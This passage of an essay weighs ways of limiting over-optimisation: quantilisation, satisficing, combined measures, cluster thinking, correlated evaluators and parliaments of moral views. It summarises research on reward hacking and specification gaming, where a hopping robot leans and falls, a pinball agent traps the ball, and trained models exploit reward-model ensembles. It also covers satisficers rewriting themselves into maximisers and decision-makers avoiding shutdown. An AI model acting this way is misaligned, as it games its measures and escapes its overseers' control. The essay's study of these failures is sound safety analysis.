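The calculation assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make an action worse than it looks. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey 2019) shows how quantilising can fail without this assumption. Suppose one trusted action in a hundred has a hidden benefit of 1,000, another has a hidden harm of 1,000, and the rest have no hidden effects. The hidden effects cancel out on average, so the trusted distribution looks safe. But if the harmful action has the highest proxy score, a quantiliser using the top 1 per cent will choose it every time. Carey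 proves that when hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Decisions that affect the whole future may well have unlimited hidden effects of both kinds.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee too. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, each of which an expert takes one time in a hundred. If the steps are independent, the expert completes all three one time in a million. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent at every step could take all three every time. Quantilising whole plans instead of single steps restores the limit, so the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. That is still a large risk if the disaster is extinction. In a world of eight billion people, it means up to 800,000 expected deaths, compared with 8,000 for the expert.

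Someone also has to supply the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where it would come from and how anyone would estimate the harm it does on average. In practice, developers would probably train a model to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why staying close to the imitator may not keep a system close to the people it imitates. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator cannot rule out actions that people would never take, so it gives them some probability, which an optimiser can exploit. If the imitator gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to something no human would do, a quantiliser using the top 0.1 per cent could do it every time without breaking its own rule.

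Cohen and colleagues proved their result for penalties on KL divergence, which are closely related to quantilisation. More training data reduces the problem only extremely slowly, because new situations keep arising. They trained an agent with such a penalty, using the language model Mixtral 8x7B as the imitator, and it exploited the weakness, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet build the ideal version.

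Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using people's recorded attempts as the trusted distribution. In one, the true aim was to make a one-legged robot hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. A system that maximised the proxy leaned over and fell. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks, but only the strictest one, which used the top 1 per cent, clearly beat plain imitation, and only in the hopping task. In the other two tasks the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These were small experiments with simple networks, but they suggest that much of the safety comes from copying people and that selecting the actions that score highest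 on the proxy may add little.

A newer design, from *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), handles unfamiliar situations differently by letting the agent believe that a huge loss is possible, although its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the imagined loss is 1,000 and the agent is already earning 0.9. A new scheme that promises 1 is then worth trying only if the agent puts the chance of the loss below about 1 in 10,000. When the agent's predicted reward drops below a fixed threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that its own optimising never causes a simply describable kind of event before a mentor has caused one. The proof doesn't cover disasters that take a long time to describe, and how reassuring it is depends on how careful the mentors are.

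### A satisficer that creates a maximiser

In 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an AI built to settle for good enough might not stay that way. Suppose an AI's goal is an expected total of at least nine paperclips. If it can rewrite its own program, one easy way to meet that goal is to turn itself into a paperclip maximiser, which will produce at least as many as a satisficer would. Rewriting itself might also be simpler than working out a plan.

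A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can succeed only by becoming a maximiser. A contestant on a game show wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine but can refuse them and get ten instead. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she will refuse the nine and get ten if she wins. This raises her expected total to nine, which meets her standard.

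Outside such contrived cases, the argument shows only that a satisficer may create a maximiser. The satisficer has no reason to prefer that to any other plan that meets the standard. This is still worrying, because the standard does not determine which acceptable plan the machine will pick. A ministry could make the same mistake by hiring a contractor to reach its modest target and paying a bonus for every extra point.

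Programmers could build the limit into the goal itself, so that only the first nine paperclips count. Armstrong regards such a machine as a maximiser with a bounded goal, which might still go to extremes to be certain of having nine. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes another approach, which is to make the expected number of paperclips equal to a target instead of at least as large. Overshooting then counts as failure, so creating a maximiser doesn't help. A target for the expected number alone still permits wild gambles, since a one-in-a-million chance of nine million paperclips also has an expected value of nine.

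Quantilisation gives a better answer. MIRI points out that building a maximiser is not usually a good way to quantilise, though it may be a good way to satisfice. If the trusted experts would build a maximiser only one time in a million, a quantiliser using the top 1 per cent would build one at most one time in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* notes, however, that a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers too. The argument also assumes that building maximisers is unusual. In an organisation where engineers launch new AI agents every day to raise some score, building one would be among the most common actions in the distribution.

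Mild systems may also seek power without creating anything. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that a system can have this tendency without maximising. Suppose a machine can reach ten outcomes, and it is switched off in only one of them. If its goal scores the outcomes at random and it picks any that scores well enough, it will avoid being switched off nine times in ten, because most outcomes require it to be running. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a similar result for choosing the best of a few random options. These results concern most possible goals, not the goals that developers would choose, and a trusted distribution in which experts routinely accept being switched off would change the odds. But they mean that a modest standard does not by itself prevent power-seeking.

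### A standard on a faulty measure

Officials who satisfice usually set their standard on the same measure a maximiser would use, so the measure's faults still affect their decisions. For example, UBS's super senior holdings easily passed every test based on value-at-risk. A standard can even cause problems, because once an option has passed, people feel free to maximise something else, as UBS did with its profits.

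A standard still reduces the incentive to game a measure. A reader of *When to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. If every extra point earns money, all of them have a reason to teach to the test. With a pass mark, good teachers who care about their pupils can teach properly and expect to pass, though weak teachers still have a reason to cheat. Another participant replied that nobody has shown that the cheating would stay limited, and if it didn't, choosing at random from those who passed would mostly select cheats. A pass mark therefore helps when most people can reach it honestly. If a ministry sets a standard that only the top 1 per cent of laboratories can meet, laboratories will behave much as if it had asked for the highest score.

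### The price of restraint

Defenders of maximising can also object that a less optimised choice is often just a worse one. This holds in the earlier example with bell-curve errors, where a ministry that chose at random from the top tenth of options instead of the top 0.01 per cent would lose more than half the achievable value and gain no protection. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, though, choosing from the top tenth gave a clearly better result.

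Quantilisation also limits how often a system picks excellent actions, just as it limits terrible ones. If only one plan in a million would prevent an engineered pandemic, a quantiliser using the top 1 per cent will choose it at most one time in 10,000. Officials could lower *q* to improve the odds, but *Embedded Agency* warns that doing so may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. Restraint is least useful for problems that ordinary methods cannot solve, which may include some existential risks.

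The case for restraint is therefore strongest when the measure is unreliable at the extremes, the harm from over-optimising is irreversible and many ordinary options are fairly good. The search for large asteroids doesn't meet the first two conditions, so settling for NASA's 90 per cent target would save money on telescopes but wouldn't make anyone safer.

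## Weighing several aims and views

Officials who settle for a good-enough result optimise a measure less aggressively, but they still rely on it. Pluralism reduces that reliance. It includes several practices, which protect against different failures.

A ministry can pursue several aims, which helps when a single measure leaves out something important, as Maxipok leaves out the quality of the future. It also helps when people can improve a number without doing the work it is meant to measure. If BP's managers had tracked overdue inspections as closely as injuries, they would have had less reason to feel safe. A ministry can also consult several models of the world. Their random errors partly cancel, which reduces regressional failure, and models that fail under different conditions offer some protection against extremal failure. Finally, a ministry can share decisions among several people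 or bodies. A contractor who has learned to please one panel then has to convince another, which makes adversarial failure less likely.

### When combining measures helps

Suppose officials have 10 units of money to divide between detecting outbreaks and making vaccines, and they think detection is slightly more valuable. They spend *x* on detection and *y* on vaccines. If they maximise 1.1*x* + *y*, each unit they move from vaccines to detection raises the score by 0.1, so they put all 10 into detection. If they maximise 1.1√*x* + √*y*, each further unit spent on either one adds less than the unit before, and the best division is about 5.5 for detection and 4.5 for vaccines.

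Suppose the true goal is the product *xy*, because detection and vaccines are each useless without the other. The first plan then scores 0, while the second scores 24.8 out of a possible 25, even though its formula is also wrong. Mistakes in the weights also matter less with the second formula. If the officials had used a weight of 0.9 instead of 1.1, the first formula would have moved all the money to vaccines, while the second would have moved only one unit.

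Pursuing a single aim can sometimes be the best policy, however. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for each turn it spends in the correct one of two squares, but doesn't know which one is correct. If it thinks the left-hand square is slightly more likely, its best policy is to stay there forever. Even someone who wanted it in the right-hand square would accept this policy in advance, provided they didn't know which square would look likelier, because a robot that went back and forth would waste turns. Armstrong thinks people fear such lopsided results because the things they value have diminishing returns. Twice as much friendship, for example, would not make up for losing all fun. If each turn in a square is worth slightly less than the last, the robot keeps returning to both.

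Separate dangers can be more like the robot's squares than like detection and vaccines. Suppose a pandemic and a nuclear war each have a 3 per cent chance of ending civilisation, and each unit of money cuts the first risk by 0.11 percentage points or the second by 0.10. Humanity has to survive both, so officials multiply the two chances of survival. Spending a budget of 10 units entirely on pandemics gives a 95.16 per cent chance of surviving both, and splitting it evenly gives 95.11 per cent. Officials therefore have a reason to spread the money if returns diminish, which is likely once a ministry has paid for the cheapest precautions against a danger, but not simply because there are several dangers.

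The best way to combine scores also depends on the errors in them. Suppose each of three panels has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of giving a worthless bid an enormous score. If officials average the scores, one such error can put the bid at the top of the list, and the chance of at least one is about three in 1,000. If they use the middle score, two panels have to make the error, and the chance of that is about three in a million. Using the lowest score would be safer still, but officials would then reject a good bid whenever any one panel underrated it.

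*Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) recommends using several metrics because they give a fuller picture than one number, and OpenAI likewise wants to use perplexity alongside other tests. But once people combine the metrics into an index, they can optimise for the index. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves under five assumptions that an optimised AI agent will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation does not cover. Neth warns that even a set of proxies can miss things that matter if nobody can measure them.

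Adding measures to a proxy can still reduce the harm from what it omits. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender, people valued four attributes, and the total started at 16. Maximising two of them lowered the total to 14.1, but maximising a third as well would have raised it to 17.3.

Manheim (2023) suggests in *Building less-flawed metrics* that officials can make an index harder to game by keeping some measures secret, picking measures at random or choosing them afterwards. Applicants may think this unfair, and public bodies sometimes have a legal duty to publish their criteria.

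### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In 2014 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued for consulting several models. His *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* contrasts two ways of reaching a decision. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess about each part of it, and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes what each one implies, and gives more weight to the more robust ones, meaning those that would probably survive more information and thought.

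Karnofsky compares two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B funds basic research that might one day help people settle space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and then marks the estimates down. A's estimate falls by half because the evidence may be overstated, and by half again because the organisation may perform badly. B's falls by 95 per cent for speculative calculations, 75 per cent for doubts about the organisation, 80 per cent because experts seem to prefer A, and 95 per cent because charities like A have a better record. These discounts leave a quarter of A's first estimate and one part in 8,000 of B's. B still ranks higher if its first estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which is easy to reach when the benefit is the whole future of humanity.

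A cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses A. A's estimated value is good and fairly trustworthy, the organisation seems better, and expert opinion and past records favour it. B's higher estimate counts only weakly against these points because it is so uncertain. A cluster thinker gives an uncertain argument limited weight, however large its conclusion. For example, an uncertain case that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty counts for no more than an uncertain case that it is 10 times as promising.

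Whether this rule is right depends on the tails of the errors and the true values. If the errors have the heavier tail, officials may lose nothing by capping very large estimates, even though a larger benefit should count for more. In the earlier log-normal example, though, a cap would discard useful information.

Karnofsky's most convincing argument for cluster thinking is that people are more likely to overlook a condition that a plan needs than to invent one it does not need, so such mistakes usually make unusual plans look too good. One mistake can change an estimate greatly. The economist Robin Hanson defended cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, with ten propositions that he thought 50 to 80 per cent likely. If each has a 65 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 1.3 per cent. If the chance for one of them is actually one in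 100,000, the combined chance falls to about one in five million.

He also points out that successful forecasters combine several models and become suspicious when one differs wildly from the rest. If one part of a forecasting system gave an answer ten billion times as large as the others, the system's designers would look for a coding error. The success of these forecasters is good evidence for cluster thinking about elections, where they find out how well they did, but weaker evidence for cluster thinking about extinction, where nobody can learn from results which perspectives deserve more weight.

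Another argument uses the example of a drunk person who thinks of a clever reason to jump from a height. Reducing the estimated benefit would not help much, because the person would choose the size of the reduction with the same impaired judgement. Refusing to do anything so unusual on the strength of one argument would be safer. Karnofsky thinks a similar limit makes it harder to justify terrible acts by their distant benefits, though he accepts that a cluster thinker can also go along with terrible beliefs that are considered normal.

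Karnofsky concedes that cluster thinking has other drawbacks. Cluster thinkers often cannot explain how they weighed their perspectives, so others find it hard to criticise the result. They may neglect differences in scale, and they are less likely to come up with new ideas or understand a subject deeply. Karnofsky admits that he at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including some effective altruists' views on the most worrying global risks. He even thinks the world needs more sequence thinking than cluster thinking. He compromises by using sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

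### Judges who make the same mistakes

Several perspectives are much less useful if they share their errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how much. If *J* judges make errors with the same variance, *σ*², and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

*σ*² × (1/*J* + *ρ* × (*J* − 1)/*J*).

With ten independent judges, the variance falls to a tenth of *σ*². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.55 of *σ*², which is a smaller reduction than two independent judges would give. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring it below half of *σ*². When a ministry picks the top bid from many equally good ones, and errors follow a bell curve, ten independent judges reduce the overestimate of the winner by about two-thirds, compared with only about a quarter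 for ten judges with a correlation of 0.5.

The judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a bid by 2, the scores are exactly what they would be if the bid were worth 2 more. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ from judge to judge, so judges who agree may all have made the same mistake.

AI developers have run into this problem when training chatbots against several reward models at once. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that a group of reward models worked better than one, and better still if the models had differed since pretraining, not only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the models had similar faults. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained on school mathematics problems using the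 combined judgement of several evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first, but fell with longer training while the evaluators' combined score kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator.

Developers can test their judges against correct answers. Afrin and Shihab note that any noise in this outside standard looks like an error that all the judges share, and they recommend comparing two standards with independent errors. A ministry has no such standard for the probability of extinction. It can choose panel members who trained in different fields and do not rely on the same few estimates, but it cannot measure how much that has helped.

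### A parliament of moral views

People can also be unsure what is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Someone torn between moral theories imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote.

Newberry and Ord imagine a parliament of delegates and favour a voting method in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small group then has something to bargain with, so a majority has a reason to look for an option that everyone can tolerate. Because a lottery could pick something that hardly anyone supports, the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. A real parliament could not use this method, because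 its members would know how the winner was chosen.

Suppose officials think two views are equally likely, one that only people now alive matter and the other that future generations matter as well. The delegates for each view score the officials' three options as follows.

| Option | Present-people delegates | Future-generations delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 10 | 1 |
| Bunkers | 1 | 10 |
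| Disease monitoring | 6 | 6 |

If the delegates fail to agree, hospitals and bunkers each have an even chance, which is worth an average of 5.5 to each side. Monitoring is worth 6 to both, so they agree on it. Adding up the scores would also favour monitoring. But suppose the future-generations delegates multiply all their scores by 100 because the future may contain vast numbers of people. A weighted sum would then favour bunkers, even if the officials thought the future-generations view only 2 per cent likely to be true. The parliament's decision would stay the same, because a view's power there depends only on its number of delegates.

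Compromise is not guaranteed. If monitoring were worth only 5 to each side, delegates who cared about average results would prefer the lottery. Newberry and Ord say that some versions of the parliament could choose such an option, but this would require a different voting rule or delegates who dislike gambling.

They also acknowledge that the parliament's majority preferences can be inconsistent. Suppose a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Officials who compared the options two at a time could cycle through them without settling on one.

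Taking decisions one at a time can also waste opportunities to trade. Suppose two views have equal numbers of delegates and there are two decisions. Winning the first is worth 10 to one side and 1 to the other, and for the second these values are reversed. If the delegates treat the decisions separately, each side can expect 5.5 in total. If they trade votes, each side gets 10. Combining more decisions into one negotiation makes such trades possible, but nobody could work out the result of a negotiation that covered every decision.

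Dividing a budget among worldviews is simpler. Officials who were 60 per cent confident in one moral view and 40 per cent confident in another could give £600 million to people who would spend it according to the first view and £400 million to people who would follow the second. GiveWell less formally considered animal suffering, global catastrophes, global health and American intellectual property law together, without settling which mattered most. Fixed shares stop any one view from taking the whole budget, but they also stop money from moving to an unusually good opportunity unless the groups can lend to each other.

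### The cost of spreading effort

If one danger matters far more than the rest, dividing the budget could be a serious mistake. Suppose a ministry has 10 units of money and faces five threats. A unit spent on one of them does 10 units of good, and a unit spent on any other does 1. Officials can put everything into the threat they rank first or spend 2 units on each. The table shows the average good each choice does. With diminishing returns, the good done by spending on a threat is the square root of the money spent, multiplied by 10 for the threat that matters most and by 1 for the others.

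| How often the top-ranked threat is the important one | Steady returns, all on one | Steady returns, even split | Diminishing returns, all on one | Diminishing returns, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | 28 | 31.6 | 19.8 |
| Half the time | 55 | 28 | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| One time in five | 28 | 28 | 8.9 | 19.8 |

A ranking of threats that is right half the time justifies concentrating money on the top one if returns are steady, but not if they diminish. When returns diminish, officials who have no idea which threat matters most do more than twice as much good by spreading the money as by concentrating it. Someone who thinks AI is by far the greatest danger can reasonably object to an even split, but first has to show that the ranking is reliable and that the next £100 million spent on AI risk would still achieve a lot. Officials could also give the top-ranked threat a larger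 share without giving it everything.

### A policy that many views support

Officials can fund work that several views support without settling these disputes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that much work on catastrophic risk is of this kind. Longtermists, who particularly want humanity's distant future to go well, often justify such work by the enormous number of people who might live later, whereas Shulman and Thornley justify it by the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety.

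Shulman and Thornley propose measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect these to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. In a population of 330 million, that saves about 181,500 lives on average. The Department of Transportation values saving a life at $7 million or more, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. At the lowest figure, the total benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years. About $517 billion of the discounted benefit goes to Americans already alive.

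The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours, and they think 0.5 points is more realistic. If the true figure were below about 0.08 points, the benefit to living Americans would not cover the cost. Their argument about pandemics is more secure because it uses a disaster that has happened. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If the annual chance of a pandemic that bad is 1 per cent, cutting it to 0.8 per cent is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

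People who care only about the present and people who care mostly about the distant future can both support this programme. They would disagree about going further, for instance by building shelters from which survivors could restart civilisation. Shulman and Thornley think that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations, and that voters would reject the second because of its high taxes and cuts to services. If so, longtermists would give up little by supporting the more modest policy. But agreement between the two sides doesn't show that the estimates of risk are right. Both would be relying on the same estimates, many of them Toby Ord's, and both would be wrong if those were too high.

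### Sharing out the decisions

Even people who agree about aims and facts may do better if they don't all make the same choice. Manheim doubts that individual maximisation suits groups, mainly because a group needs people to specialise. Directing students who have heard of effective altruism to AI safety instead of climate change might make sense if they are 1 per cent of all students, but if they are 25 per cent, it would be much better for them to do a variety of things. Even AI safety needs writers, graphic designers and historians, and those roles go unfilled if everyone goes straight for the most obviously valuable jobs.

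The same thing can happen with money. Suppose a hundred donors have £1 million each. The best project saves 10 lives per million pounds but can use only £20 million, and several others save 8 lives per million with the same limit. If every donor funds the best project, they save 200 lives and waste £80 million. If they fully fund the best project and four of the others, they save 840. The sensible maximiser Chappell defends would notice what the others were giving and choose another project. When a reader raised a similar defence, Manheim replied that he was criticising the belief that people should do only the best thing and refuse to do lesser good things.

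Independent funders also protect a field against one panel's mistakes, provided they don't all overlook the same thing, as the independent AI systems built to make paperclips, staples and thumb-tacks did. Independence is dangerous, however, when any one decision-maker can cause irreversible harm. Suppose ten agencies can each approve a hazardous experiment, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly doing so. If one approval is enough, the sponsor can keep applying until an agency agrees, and the experiment has about a 40 per cent chance of going ahead. If three particular agencies must all approve it, the chance is about one in 8,000. But if each agency independently approves 80 per cent of good projects, requiring all three approvals would block about half of them. It therefore makes sense to require several approvals for irreversible actions and to let funders act alone on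 ordinary ones.

### Noticing failure

A ministry can hide a bad year more easily with twelve targets than with one, because it can usually point to some success among the twelve. If each of twelve measures has an independent 5 per cent chance of showing a marked improvement by luck, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one will. Manheim also warns that complicated measures cost more and may motivate people less. He thinks that when committee members with conflicting goals choose a measure as a compromise without resolving the conflict, the result is often worse than having no measure at all.

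Officials can reduce this problem by using only a few measures and writing down beforehand what results would count as failure. That makes failure harder to excuse but gives anyone who wants to game the measures time to prepare. Choosing the measures afterwards makes gaming harder but lets officials pick the flattering ones. An outside auditor could fix the measures in advance and keep some secret until the end of the year, though both the ministry and the people it funds would have to trust the auditor.
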